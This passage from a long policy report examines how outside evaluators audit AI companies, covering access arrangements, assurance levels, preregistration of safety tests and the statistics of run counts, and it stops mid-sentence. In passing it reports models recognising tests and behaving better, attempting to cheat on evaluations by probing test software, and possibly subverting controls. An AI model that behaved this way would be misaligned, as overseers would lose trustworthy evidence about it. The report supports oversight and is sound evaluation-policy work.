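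The measures that institutions adopt most readily tend to have the weakest evidence behind them. Codes of conduct, qualifications, limits on side business and one-off inquiries all leave the client with most of its power over the checker. They may still be worth having. The Gujarat trial found widespread false reporting under the old certification rules, but it kept those rules in both groups, so it doesn't show that they were useless.

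Rechecking has the broadest support. It was part of the package that worked in Gujarat, it is close to what the PCAOB does, and Russell's short reanalysis was a simple version of it. It seems to help even when the client still pays the auditor, as public companies do. But the people doing the rechecks need to choose the sample themselves and keep it secret. The PCAOB's leak shows why secrecy matters, and Oxburgh's list of papers shows how much suspicion a sample can attract when the institution under review helps to choose it.

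Larkfield can't arrange a central pool of reviewers by Friday, but it can pay the whole fee in advance and give up any right to edit the report or delay its publication. It could also ask the researcher who found the fault to choose which of Larkfield's other test results the reviewer regrades first. If those results hold up, the researcher will be a more convincing witness than anyone Larkfield pays.

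## Arranging independent checks on AI companies

Larkfield has promised its reviewer full access to the test records. That access may matter more than the choice of reviewer, because even an honest expert who sees only the system card can check little more than the card's arithmetic.

### What different kinds of access can reveal

Anyone with an account can test a model through the public product and publish the results without asking the company. This can be enough to show that a claim is wrong. Llama 4's advertised rating lost credibility once LMArena ranked the version that people could download. But outsiders could not tell how many versions Meta had tried in private. Public testing also happens after release, and a model's safeguards may block the answers that would reveal a dangerous skill.

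Some companies give testers privileged access to a model, such as an unreleased version, a version with its safeguards switched off, or its chain of thought. OpenAI has given outside testers early versions of its models since GPT-4. Testers with this access can catch weak elicitation, because they can try harder than the company did to draw out what the model can do. But they usually can't confirm that they received the version the company will sell, and a model that recognises a test may behave better during it.

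Apollo Research points out that some of the worst risks may arise while a company uses a model internally, long before release, and that these risks depend as much on the company's monitoring as on the model. It argues that testing finished models could not have caught a recent incident involving Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, because the problem arose much earlier in development.

Access to records and staff is better for catching selective reporting. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* drew on five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version of a risk report, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. Such reviews can also correct the public record. METR (2026) expected Anthropic to revise its public report in the ways the updated review anticipated.

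*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a difference between Anthropic's public and private statements that only someone with the private documents could have noticed. Anthropic said publicly in August that AI had sped up its research a good deal but had not yet doubled its pace. A private version of the report put the central estimate just below a twofold speedup and said this was more likely too high than too low, but added that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. The public statement sounded more certain than the private one, though it wasn't false.

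A reviewer who relies on documents the company selects will miss whatever the company leaves out, deliberately or by accident. Evaluators placed inside the company have a better chance of finding a test run that nobody mentioned, because they can follow a model through training and compare what different employees tell them. They can still miss deleted records or be misled by a story that several employees have agreed on. After months in the same office, they may also become reluctant to embarrass their hosts.

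### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which tell readers how much an auditor had to take on trust.

| Level | What the auditor assumes about the company | Status in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | The information it supplies is largely honest; conclusions mainly concern one system | The best current practice, and the recommended baseline |
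| AAL-2 | Less, because the auditor sees more private information and examines the whole company | A near-term goal for the leading companies |
| AAL-3 | Less again, across all the relevant systems, procedures and risks | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | No assumption of honesty; the auditor can rule out any deception large enough to matter | Not yet feasible |

Brundage and colleagues think the top two levels are not yet feasible, technically or organisationally, because the methods and procedures they require are immature. They want companies, governments and philanthropists to pay for research and early trials. To rule out deception at Larkfield, for example, an auditor would have to establish that no engineer had run the virus test on another machine and deleted the result. Logs controlled by Larkfield's staff can't prove that. The auditor would also need proof that the model under test was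 the one customers use, and Larkfield would want proof that the auditor couldn't steal it.

Several of the paper's authors work for evaluators, including METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which stand to gain from more auditing. The scale is still useful, because without it "independently audited" can mean almost anything. The paper also recommends that auditors state the conditions under which each finding holds, and that the finding lapse when those conditions change. A verdict on Larkfield's model in March may be of little use in judging the model after an update in April.

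### What the companies have agreed to

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to give outside evaluators employee-like access, and OpenAI's Sam Altman followed with a similar pledge. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, announced that a team from METR had begun work. The six METR staff have company laptops, desks and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's risk assessors, according to a Ukrainian report by Сизов (2026), *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*. Anthropic can't veto METR's reports, but it can require redactions in narrow categories set in advance, such as customer data and details of a model's architecture. METR may say publicly whether it thinks the redactions were justified.

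Anthropic has a separate arrangement with the consulting firm Accenture. *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (Anthropic, 2026) says each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years. It acknowledges that there are no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report, and no settled way to fund them. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, reports that Anthropic is paying Accenture but thinks pooled or government funding would be better. Accenture is big enough to survive losing one client, which a small evaluator might not be. But it earns money by helping businesses adopt AI, so it has a commercial interest in people believing that AI is safe.

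OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, set out agreements with four organisations, each with its own task:

- **Apollo Research** has six people inside OpenAI for four months. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says they will investigate whether models try to subvert the controls on them, and whether anyone reading the models' reasoning could tell.
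- **METR** will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, meaning training that rewards a model for successful attempts.
- **Transluce** will spend six weeks judging the quality of OpenAI's internal tests for problems such as deception.
- **Goodfire**, which studies the inner workings of models, will report mainly to OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks this looks a lot like contract work.

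Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the pilot's terms in unusual detail and says they don't amount to employee-like access. OpenAI vets the staff Transluce sends and decides whether to grant requests for more material, but Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused.

Government institutes, such as Britain's AISI and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, don't need the companies' money but still need access to their models. Anthropic's pause on outside hacking tests of unreleased models showed how easily a company can stop such work.

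| | METR at Anthropic | Accenture at Anthropic | Transluce at OpenAI | AISI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment | None for its autumn assessment, apart from free use of Anthropic's models | Anthropic pays | None, but OpenAI covers computing costs | The UK government pays |
| Scope | Risks, incidents and safety practices | Models, alignment and safeguards | Selected tests and models | Models that companies agree to provide |
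| Redaction | Narrow categories, under the October terms | Probably subject to Anthropic's sign-off | Intellectual property and other non-public information | Depends on agreements with each company |
| Delay | Anthropic can't block publication | Possible while awaiting sign-off | OpenAI can request one | Depends on agreements with each company |
| Bad news | METR can publish it and criticise redactions | Probably needs sign-off | Transluce can publish it, except about internal-only models | AISI has published it, for example about GPT-6 Astra |

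The entries for Accenture are an inference. Anthropic says it reviews and signs off on reports from new evaluators while they learn how its models work (Stan, 2026, *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says*), and Accenture is new to this role.

*OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's principles for assessors include time to fix problems before publication. This delay makes sense when a finding would show attackers how to bypass a safeguard, but a delay with no fixed end could keep a bad result unpublished until after the launch it should have affected.

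### Depending on the company's goodwill

In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff and Anthropic can revoke any authority it grants. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of them. Gyges writes that an accountant with comparable ties to a client would probably have to withdraw.

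OpenAI's pilot supports the worry about goodwill. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that the pilot appeared much more restrictive than the access Altman had promised. In early December Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, complained that OpenAI was limiting Apollo's assessment to "one part of one model's training". *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI called this a mischaracterisation. OpenAI's announcement, as Mowshowitz quotes it, had offered Apollo "selected public and unreleased models and training checkpoints". The plural "models" supports Apollo's complaint, though "selected" left the choice to OpenAI. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that other researchers warned the limits could prevent Apollo from reaching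 any definitive finding.

The best reply to Gyges is that the public learned of this dispute within three weeks, because Apollo had insisted on the right to explain the limits of its work. That right doesn't give Apollo access to OpenAI's records, but it makes it harder for OpenAI to present a narrow check as a broad one. Mowshowitz also gives OpenAI some credit for inviting credible evaluators when nobody required it to. Still, if a company can narrow an investigation after announcing it, the company keeps a good deal of control over the result. If Apollo can't reach a conclusion, people should treat the question as open rather than assume OpenAI passed.

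### Too few evaluators

In the autumn METR assessed how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, using a small team for such a large company. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR used the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff for just over eleven weeks and held about 15 interviews.

To see what a shortage of people costs, suppose a company publishes 60 safety results, staff have manipulated three of them, and evaluators have time to examine 15 properly. If they choose at random, the chance that they examine at least one manipulated result is

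1 − (45 × 44 × 43) / (60 × 59 × 58) ≈ 0.59

If a team twice the size examines 30 results, the chance of finding an unsound one rises to 0.88. But if the company steers the team towards results it knows to be sound, the chance is zero whatever the team's size. Hiring more evaluators therefore helps much less if the company still chooses what they examine.

Accenture could add staff faster than a nonprofit, and Brundage and colleagues suggest that smaller evaluators could subcontract or form consortia. Stan reports that companies and evaluators have discussed banning reviewers from working at two labs at once, to protect trade secrets. Such a ban would make the shortage worse. METR has agreements with both Anthropic and OpenAI. If the ban covered whole organisations as well as individual staff, METR would have to drop one of them and would depend more on the other's goodwill.

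### Secrets that readers can't check

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) shows how much evidence confidentiality can keep from readers. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative for them. Under this assessment, which began in August, Anthropic could redact any non-public information, a much broader right than under the categories it announced in October.

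Anthropic said it was removing information that could help other developers move faster. That is a reasonable concern, especially in a report about the dangers of moving too fast. METR also published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, so readers know roughly where the gaps are. But they can't judge whether METR interpreted the missing evidence correctly, and METR says much of it had several plausible interpretations.

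Someone outside the evaluator should be able to read the full report. Transluce will give its unredacted findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The committee is meant to be independent of management but is still part of OpenAI's structure. Brundage and colleagues suggest that regulators receive full reports in some cases, which would be a stronger safeguard.

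Evaluators should also publish their terms before they start. Epoch AI learned from FrontierMath how bad it looks when such terms come out later.

### When the evaluator is wrong

An independent evaluator can still be wrong. Huo (2026), in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, reports doubts about both the science of evaluation and the evaluators' independence. AISI's incident in July showed that a government institute can run a badly designed test. Even careful work can leave wide uncertainty. METR's main estimate from Anthropic's benchmark scores was that progress had sped up by a factor of 1.9, but other reasonable analyses of the data gave factors from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4.

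Independent checks are getting harder because models can sometimes tell when they are being tested. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026), who summarise the views of more than 100 contributors, list among their priorities tests that still work in such cases, backed by secure access for independent third parties.

Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes building each assessment around specific safety claims that evaluators try to verify or falsify. A claim like "Our safeguards are strong" is almost impossible to check. If Larkfield claims that its model refuses at least 95% of a defined set of requests about viruses, one evaluator can test the claim and another can check the first evaluator's work. The second evaluator should choose its own sample, for the same reason that surprise rechecks worked in Gujarat.

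### Should a regulator choose the evaluators?

Brundage and colleagues recommend accrediting AI auditors and creating an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the PCAOB, that could withdraw accreditation. Accreditation would keep out people who don't know how to test a model. It would do less to prevent leniency, since Gujarat's environmental auditors were qualified and many still filed false reports for the plants that chose and paid them. Having a regulator assign evaluators to companies would address leniency more directly.

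Opponents can fairly object that a regulator may lack the skill to choose evaluators well, or may favour those whose politics it likes. Brundage and colleagues prefer private auditors partly because governments may lack expertise or move too slowly. Governments' own testing has also drawn criticism, including in Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals*. And with only a handful of qualified organisations, a regulator would keep assigning the same ones. It probably makes sense to accredit evaluators now, pay them through a levy on the companies, and begin random assignment once there are enough of them.

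Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) describes three major proposals before Congress for more direct government involvement, none of which had become law by 4 December. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models, without overriding stronger state laws.

- **The FRONTIER Act**, from Representative Lori Trahan, sets no binding federal safety standards, so evaluators would have less to hold a company to.
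- **The MONITOR Act**, from Senator Adam Schiff, would require approval before a company released an advanced model. A company that refused to cooperate with testing could then lose its launch.
- **The SAFE AI Act** would place government evaluators inside AI companies. It is still a discussion draft, with one Republican backer, and most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

The SAFE AI Act comes closest to answering Gyges because access would depend on law rather than a company's promise. It would still need enough competent people to do the work.

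### One manipulated result under two arrangements

Suppose a company called Tarnside has promised extra safeguards if its new model can complete half of 40 hacking tasks. Engineers run the test six times with different amounts of computing power, and the model's scores range from 30% to 65%. A manager reports only the 30% score, moves the other five runs to a restricted folder and tells colleagues that those runs were faulty.

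Tarnside might run a limited pilot on terms like those OpenAI gave Transluce and Apollo, or it might give evaluators employee-like access on Anthropic's October terms.

| Check | Limited pilot | Employee-like access |
|---|---|---|
| Regrade the reported run | Misses the manipulation; the 30% is genuine | Misses it too |
| Repeat the test with more computing power | Shows that 30% is too low, but not that anyone hid a result | The same |
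| Look for other runs | Evaluators must ask, and Tarnside can refuse | Computing records show six runs, and evaluators can ask where the other five went |
| Talk to an engineer | May learn of the missing runs, but can't publish this unless Tarnside confirms it or other evidence proves it | Can follow up the tip in internal records |
| Publish | Nothing about the model if it is for internal use only | Can report the hidden runs, with narrow redactions |

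The limited pilot could still do some good. If Tarnside refused to hand over its other runs or to confirm what the engineer had said, the evaluators could publish the refusal, and readers might draw their own conclusions.

A team with employee-like access would catch the manipulation only if it checked the computing records for this result, and six people with 60 results to examine might never do so. If the engineers had used an unlogged machine and then deleted the five runs, neither team would find them. Either team could still discover the model's real skill by repeating the test with enough computing power, and Tarnside would then have to switch on the safeguards. But without the deleted runs or a witness, the manager could pass off the original result as an honest failure of elicitation.

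## Registering a safety evaluation before it is run

Tarnside could pass off its 30% score as an honest result because nobody outside the company knew how many times it had run the test. Suppose it had filed a dated plan with a public registry before the first run, promising to run the test six times at stated levels of computing power and publish every score. Anyone who compared the plan with the system card would then have noticed that five scores were missing, without needing a witness or the company's logs.

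Preregistration also stops honest staff from fooling themselves. Every test involves small decisions, such as whether to drop a run that crashed, and people who have already seen the scores can usually justify the choice that suits them.

A registered report goes further than registration alone. Researchers send a journal their question and methods, and reviewers criticise the plan. Before there are any results, the journal agrees to publish the study. A disappointing result can't stop publication, so the researchers have less reason to hide it or make it look better than it is. Chambers and Tzavella (2021) review early evidence that the format is working as intended, but warn that it won't solve every problem of unreliable research. Most of the evidence on registration and registered reports comes from medicine and psychology, and it applies to AI by analogy.

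### How medicine came to register trials

For decades a drug company could run several trials and publish only the ones that went well. In 1997 Congress ordered a public registry, which opened in 2000 as ClinicalTrials.gov, but the law covered only treatments for serious or life-threatening diseases. In 2004 New York's attorney general sued GlaxoSmithKline, accusing it of concealing unfavourable trials of its antidepressant Paxil in children and adolescents. The company settled without admitting wrongdoing and agreed to post its trial results online.

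Later that year, the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors announced that its members would publish a trial only if researchers had registered it before enrolling the first patient. The rule took effect in July 2005. Researchers had a strong reason to comply, because an unregistered trial could no longer appear in the leading journals. A 2007 US law extended compulsory registration to most drug and device trials beyond the earliest stage. It also required the results of many of these trials to be posted, generally within a year of finishing, whether or not a journal had accepted them.

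AI companies publish their own system cards, so no journal editor can require them to register evaluations first. A regulator or a large customer would have to enforce registration by refusing results from unregistered evaluations.

### Fewer successes after registration

*Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examined 55 large trials of drugs and supplements for heart disease, all funded by one US government institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on their main outcome. Of the 25 published from 2000 onwards, two (8%) did. Researchers had registered all of the later trials before publication and none of the earlier ones.

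Researchers' freedom to choose an outcome after the trial could explain much of the difference. In 12 of the 25 registered trials, the treatment had a significant benefit on a heart-related measure other than the main outcome. If researchers had been able to make those measures the main outcome, about half the later trials could have reported success, close to the earlier 57%.

Kaplan and Irvin say they can't show registration caused the change. They found no sign that the later trials faced tougher comparisons, since 60% of the earlier trials and 64% of the later ones used a placebo comparison. But routine heart care had improved, which left new treatments less room to help, and the institute had become more involved in running trials. Their tables also show that funding for 18 of the 25 later trials had started before 2000, when the registry opened, so those researchers probably registered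 partway through. They may still have named their outcomes before seeing the results, but the study doesn't cleanly test the effect of registering plans before a trial begins.

Psychology shows a similar gap. Scheel, Schijen and Lakens (2021), in *An Excess of Positive Results*, compared the first hypothesis in each of 71 registered reports and 152 ordinary papers. The results supported it in 96% of the ordinary papers and 44% of the registered reports. Scheel and colleagues consider less publication bias and fewer false positives a plausible explanation. But part of the gap may arise because researchers choose the format themselves, and those who doubt a hypothesis have more to gain from a journal's promise to publish whatever they find.

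A dated plan without that promise has a weaker record. When researchers matched 193 preregistered psychology studies with 193 unregistered ones, the share of positive results was almost identical, at 69% and 68%, though the preregistered studies had larger samples, with a median of 216 people against 116. The two comparisons counted results differently, so they don't prove that the promise makes the difference, but they are a good reason to include it whenever a safety test is registered.

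### Plans that nobody checks

Registration achieves little if researchers can depart from the plan without anyone noticing. *Comparison of Clinical Trial Changes in Primary Outcome* checked 559 published medical trials against their registry entries. Researchers had registered 92 of them only after the trial ended, and 74 entries gave no clear main outcome. Of the 389 trials with a clear main outcome registered in time, 130 (33%) had changed at least one main outcome by publication. Only 259 of the 559 trials (46%) had registered a clear main outcome in time and kept to it.

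That rate of switching is typical. *Comparison of registered and published outcomes in randomized controlled trials* (Jones, Keil and colleagues, 2015) reviewed 27 studies, and the median study found a discrepancy in 31% of trials. Switching often makes the treatment look better. *Discrepancies between pre-specified and reported primary outcomes* covered trials in journals about digestive and liver diseases and found that 32 of 56 discrepancies favoured a statistically significant result. Most of those 32 involved dropping a registered outcome that had failed or adding a new one that had succeeded.

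In *COMPare*, Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019) tried to get such changes corrected. They checked all 67 trials that five leading medical journals published over six weeks, found undeclared discrepancies in 58, and wrote to the journals about each one. The journals published 23 of the letters, and two journals rejected every letter they received. All five had endorsed reporting guidelines that allow researchers to change an outcome as long as they say so. Checking a trial took one to seven hours, so a registry of AI tests would need to pay someone to do this work.

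#### A retracted paper about rigour

In 2023 *Nature Human Behaviour* published a paper by Protzko and colleagues that seemed to show that careful methods work well. According to UC Santa Barbara, four laboratories had spent six years discovering and replicating 16 new findings, using preregistration and large samples. The Center for Open Science, whose executive director co-authored the paper, promoted it as a sign that rigorous research could replicate well.

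The journal retracted the paper in September 2024. One of the reviewers in the journal's investigation quotes the retraction notice in a blog post, *Well, today we find our heroes flying along smoothly…* (Jessica, 2024). The notice cites a "lack of preregistration for measures and analyses supporting the titular claim", which the paper had said were preregistered. It also says that the authors misstated what they had designed the project to test, and chose some measures and analyses when they already knew the data. The paper had also said that its pilot studies were preregistered, but Jessica searched the project's files and found only a handful of those preregistrations.

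The project had registrations, but they didn't cover the claim in the paper's title, and many people had praised the paper before critics checked them. Anyone who reads that an AI test was "preregistered" should therefore open the plan, check its date, and see whether it includes the exact measure behind the company's conclusion.

### AI tests that had a plan

In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) calls preregistration "virtually non-existent" in AI safety evaluation. The study is itself one of the few that were preregistered. Gringras tested whether a model's safety scores change when it runs inside a "scaffold", software that lets it use tools or divide up a task, using six models and 60,112 scored answers. One scaffold, which split questions into pieces, lowered the combined safety score by 7.3 percentage points.

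Gringras had also registered that a change of up to two points in either direction would not count as meaningful. Two other scaffolds lowered scores by 0.8 points, which was statistically detectable but within that margin. Without the margin, a critic could have called the same result a proven harm, and a company could have called it negligible.

The plan made mistakes visible, though it didn't prevent them. The 500 questions registered as a test of sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear, turned out not to test a safety property. Gringras added a proper sycophancy test through a dated addendum and kept the original questions as a comparison. The paper also lists its departures from the plan, including a misconfigured limit on answer length and a different main statistical model. The plan called for new questions in a follow-up experiment, but all 600 came from the main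 study. The paper discloses this and reports that experiment only descriptively.

The study also shows that a registration has to specify when to exclude records and how to score refusals. Gringras excluded 2,000 records because the service had supplied Gemini 2.5 Pro instead of Gemini 3 Pro. Scoring refusals by keyword, instead of with a language model as judge, would have created, reversed or overstated four of the study's five exploratory findings.

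#### The trial of novices in biology

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI helps beginners do laboratory work of the kind needed to make a virus. They randomly assigned 153 people, most of them undergraduates, to use either the internet alone or the internet plus leading AI models with some safeguards off. The participants spent eight weeks working in a laboratory with harmless materials. The main outcome was completing three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%).

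The researchers registered the trial before participants began. They registered the detailed analysis plan after the start, but before anyone analysing the data knew which participants had used AI. By their own account they kept to the planned main outcome, and they disclose several changes:

| Change | When they made it | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|
| An easier pass mark in pipetting, so that people could move on to later tasks | Day 2 | More people in both groups could try the core tasks |
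| A statistical test better suited to rare successes | Before unblinding | A sounder comparison of small numbers |
| A fivefold cut in the amount of virus that counted as success | After the laboratory work, before unblinding | More successes possible in both groups |
| New models that pooled evidence from all the tasks | After the results | Useful clues, which the paper labels as post hoc |

The cut in the virus threshold deserves the most suspicion because it came so late. The researchers say participants had received too little material to reach the original threshold, and that they based the new one on what their staff could achieve. Since they didn't know who had used AI, they couldn't have chosen a threshold to favour either group. Overall, the trial followed its plan well and disclosed its departures from it.

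Registration matters here because the trial's results can be reported in several ways. Among people who attended nearly every session, 80% of those with AI succeeded at growing cells, compared with 63% of those without, a statistically significant difference. In the pooled models, AI appears to make success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, though the plausible range is 0.74 to 2.62. Someone who wanted to raise alarm could lead with either result. The registration shows that the main question was about the three core tasks, where the trial found no significant benefit.

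Registration also helps readers see how little that result rules out. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. Actual rates were so low that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The models also date from mid-2025, so the result is weak evidence about those on sale in late 2026.

Publication of the trial's findings depended on an advisory board, which weighed the risks of releasing them and authorised publication. Two funders each had a seat on the board, and one of them was the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by AI companies. Reviewing dangerous details makes sense, but researchers should state in the registration what such a board may withhold. Otherwise, the board could block an unwelcome result in the name of safety.

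#### Reporting standards

STREAM, the standard that McCaslin and colleagues proposed for chemical and biological tests, covers reporting, which comes after the test. Its 28 criteria, in six categories, set out what a company should report and come with examples of good reporting. McCaslin and colleagues call it a starting point that will need updating. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) applied the criteria to three companies' reports from spring 2025. Those reports came out before the standard did, so the comparison describes ordinary practice at the time rather than broken promises.

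A company could meet every reporting criterion for the one test it chose to publish and leave out three other tests. Reuel and colleagues include preregistration and other pre-test steps in their broader framework for reporting AI results, but they leave those commitments to registration systems separate from their public database. STREAM would be a good template for both the registration and the final report. A company could fill in what it can before the test, add the results afterwards, and publish the two versions side by side.

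### A registration Larkfield could use

Suppose Larkfield wants to know whether its next model can break into a company's computer network without human help. It might register the following plan:

| Item | Commitment |
|---|---|
| Model | The version intended for release, identified by a digital fingerprint of its files, with safeguards off. If Larkfield releases another version, it will repeat the test or say that the result doesn't cover it. |
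| Tasks | Six simulated networks, ten runs on each. Nobody has used them for training or practice, and a human specialist has solved all six. |
| Check of the scoring | Before the first run, staff replay the specialist's solutions. The scoring program must mark all six as successes. |
| Elicitation | Two engineers spend three weeks improving the model's instructions and tools on separate practice networks, then freeze them. Each run gets 48 hours and $2,000 of computing. |
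| Number of runs | 60 valid runs. |
| Success | The model retrieves a named file from the last machine. Two people read every transcript. |
| Cheating | If the model gets the file by a forbidden route, the run counts as a success. If it tries to cheat and fails, staff block the shortcut and repeat the run. If more than 12 runs need repeating, the test has no valid result. |
| Broken runs | A reviewer who doesn't know the outcome decides whether a run was broken. Staff replace it and keep the record. |
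| Decision | One success, or no valid result, means extra safeguards before release. With no successes, Larkfield may report "none in 60 runs" but not that the model can't do it. |
| Stopping | Staff finish all 60 runs, even after a success. They stop early only in an emergency, and an unfinished test has no valid result. |
| Interim results | Only the testers and a safety monitor see them. The monitor can order safeguards or stop a run at any time. The launch team sees nothing until staff have scored the last run. |
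| Changes | Larkfield dates and explains each change, and states who had seen which results. |
| Publication | Within 30 days of the last run, even if Larkfield cancels the release. It will publish the successes on each network, every repeated or excluded run and every change of plan. It may withhold attack methods but not the counts. |

Some of these choices are debatable, and the cheating rule is the hardest. METR's estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol ranged from 11 hours to over 270 depending on how it treated cheating, so Larkfield has to choose a treatment before it knows which one helps. It chose a cautious rule because a needless safeguard does less harm than a missed danger. The limit of 12 repeats allows for some failed attempts to cheat, since AISI found attempts by every model it checked. Those models used many different methods, including searching the internet for solutions and probing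 the test software, so staff can't expect to block every shortcut in advance.

The scoring check comes from Larkfield's experience with its virus test. Registration alone would not have prevented the flaw in that test, since staff could have registered the 150-word cut-off without noticing its effect. Replaying a known correct answer would have exposed the problem in minutes.

#### Why 60 runs

If a model succeeds 5% of the time and the runs are independent, the chance that it fails all 60 is

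0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 0.046

or about 4.6%. That is just below the usual 5% limit, and 59 runs would be the minimum. If some networks are easier than others and 5% is the average, the chance of 60 failures is smaller still.

Now suppose that Larkfield does the whole test four times and publishes only the most reassuring result. The chance that at least one of the four shows no successes is

1 − (1 − 0.046)⁴ ≈ 0.17

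so the risk of wrongly reporting "none" almost quadruples, to about 17%. If Larkfield had to publish all four tests, readers would see a clean record only if all 240 runs failed, and the chance of that is about 1 in 220,000.

| True success rate | Chance of no success in one test of 60 runs | Chance that the best of four tests shows none |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 55% | 96% |
| 2% | 30% | 76% |
| 5% | 4.6% | 17% |
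| 10% | 0.2% | 0.7% |

The top row shows that the test has limits even when everyone behaves well. A model that succeeds 1% of the time will pass more often than not, yet a criminal who let it try 100 times would have a 63% chance of at least one success. Larkfield would need 299 runs to bring the chance of missing a 1% success rate below 5%. It should first decide what success rate would worry it, then calculate the number of runs from that.

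The other rules, on when to stop and how to handle crashed runs, keep the same calculation valid. If staff stopped after 30 clean runs because the launch was close, a model with a 5% success rate would pass 21% of the time. If 12 of the 60 runs crashed and nobody replaced them, the same model would pass 8.5% of the time.

These figures assume that the runs fail independently. A faulty tool could make all 60 fail for the same reason, and they would then count as one piece of evidence. This is another reason to replay a known solution with the same tools the model will have.

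### Objections

Most of the plan doesn't depend on the model, so it can stay fixed even when models change quickly. Larkfield can register the tasks, scoring and decision rule once, then add a line with the fingerprint of each new version. The biology trial instead gave participants access to three companies' leading models, so they got GPT-5 on day 28 and a new Claude model on day 35. As a result, its findings can't be attributed to any single model.

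Testers also need freedom to explore, since some of the most worrying behaviour is behaviour nobody thought to look for. Registration allows this. Gringras ran an extra experiment after an unexpected result, fixed its design before collecting the data and still labelled it exploratory. Larkfield's engineers can try whatever they like on the practice networks. If they find a danger outside the plan, they should act on it at once. Unplanned evidence of safety should get less credit. It can justify another registered test, but it shouldn't cancel safeguards that the original test triggered.

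A public plan might also help a developer train its model to pass. This is a serious problem for outside evaluators, but it matters little when a company tests its own model, because its staff know the tasks anyway. Outside evaluators can publish the kind of task, the number of runs and the decision rule while keeping the tasks private, or they can deposit the full plan under seal and open it after the test.

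A company might test its model in secret and register a plan only once it knew the results, as some researchers did with drug trials. Larkfield could make this harder by registering before the final version has finished training and adding the fingerprint on the day of the test. It could still learn a lot by testing earlier versions, so evaluators with access to its computing records should look for unregistered runs.

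The most awkward objection is that a company can register many plans and publish only the result it likes. Four registered tests with three missing results carry the same 17% risk as four secret ones, but readers can count the registered tests, which they couldn't do with the 27 private versions of Llama 4. If readers know that a clean result is the best of four, they can ask for 86 runs in each test instead of 60, which brings the risk back below 5%. For that to work, the registry has to list every plan under the model's name and show which results are overdue. A regulator could also treat an overdue result as a failed test, so that a company would gain nothing by hiding a bad score.

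## Sharing data and logs without spoiling the test

A registry lets outsiders count Larkfield's tests, but they need the underlying records to check whether any one result is right. Two cases, one from economics and one from medicine, show how much it matters whether critics get such records. Both apply to AI by analogy.

### A spreadsheet that critics could open

In 2010 the economists Carmen Reinhart and Kenneth Rogoff published a paper on government debt in 20 rich countries between 1946 and 2009. They reported that economies shrank by an average of 0.1% a year when government debt was above 90% of GDP (a country's yearly output), but grew by about 3 or 4% a year when debt was lower. Politicians in the United States and Europe cited the paper to argue for cutting public spending.

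Herndon, Ash and Pollin (2013), in *Does high public debt consistently stifle economic growth?*, describe trying to reproduce Reinhart and Rogoff's result from the historical data the two had posted on their website. They couldn't, because the public files didn't show which data series, years and methods the original paper had used. They asked for the working spreadsheet, which Reinhart and Rogoff sent on 4 April 2013, and the critique was online eleven days later.

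A formula that should have averaged rows 30 to 49 stopped at row 44, which left out Australia, Austria, Belgium, Canada and Denmark. This is an embarrassing mistake, but it accounts for little of the error in the published figure:

| How the average is calculated | Average growth with debt above 90% of GDP |
|---|---|
| All available data, every year counting equally | 2.2% |
| With the formula error only | 1.9% |
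| With some early years missing for three countries | 1.9% |
| With every country counting equally, however many years it contributed | 1.9% |
| Missing years and equal countries, but no formula error | 0.3% |
| All three | 0.0% |
| All three, plus a figure copied wrongly (as published) | −0.1% |

Most of the damage came from two choices that did little harm separately. Leaving out New Zealand's figures for 1946–49 meant that the country contributed only 1951, when its economy shrank by 7.6%. Because Reinhart and Rogoff averaged each country first and then averaged the countries, that one year counted for as much as Britain's 19 years. The copying mistake turned −7.6 into −7.9, and the published figure is simply

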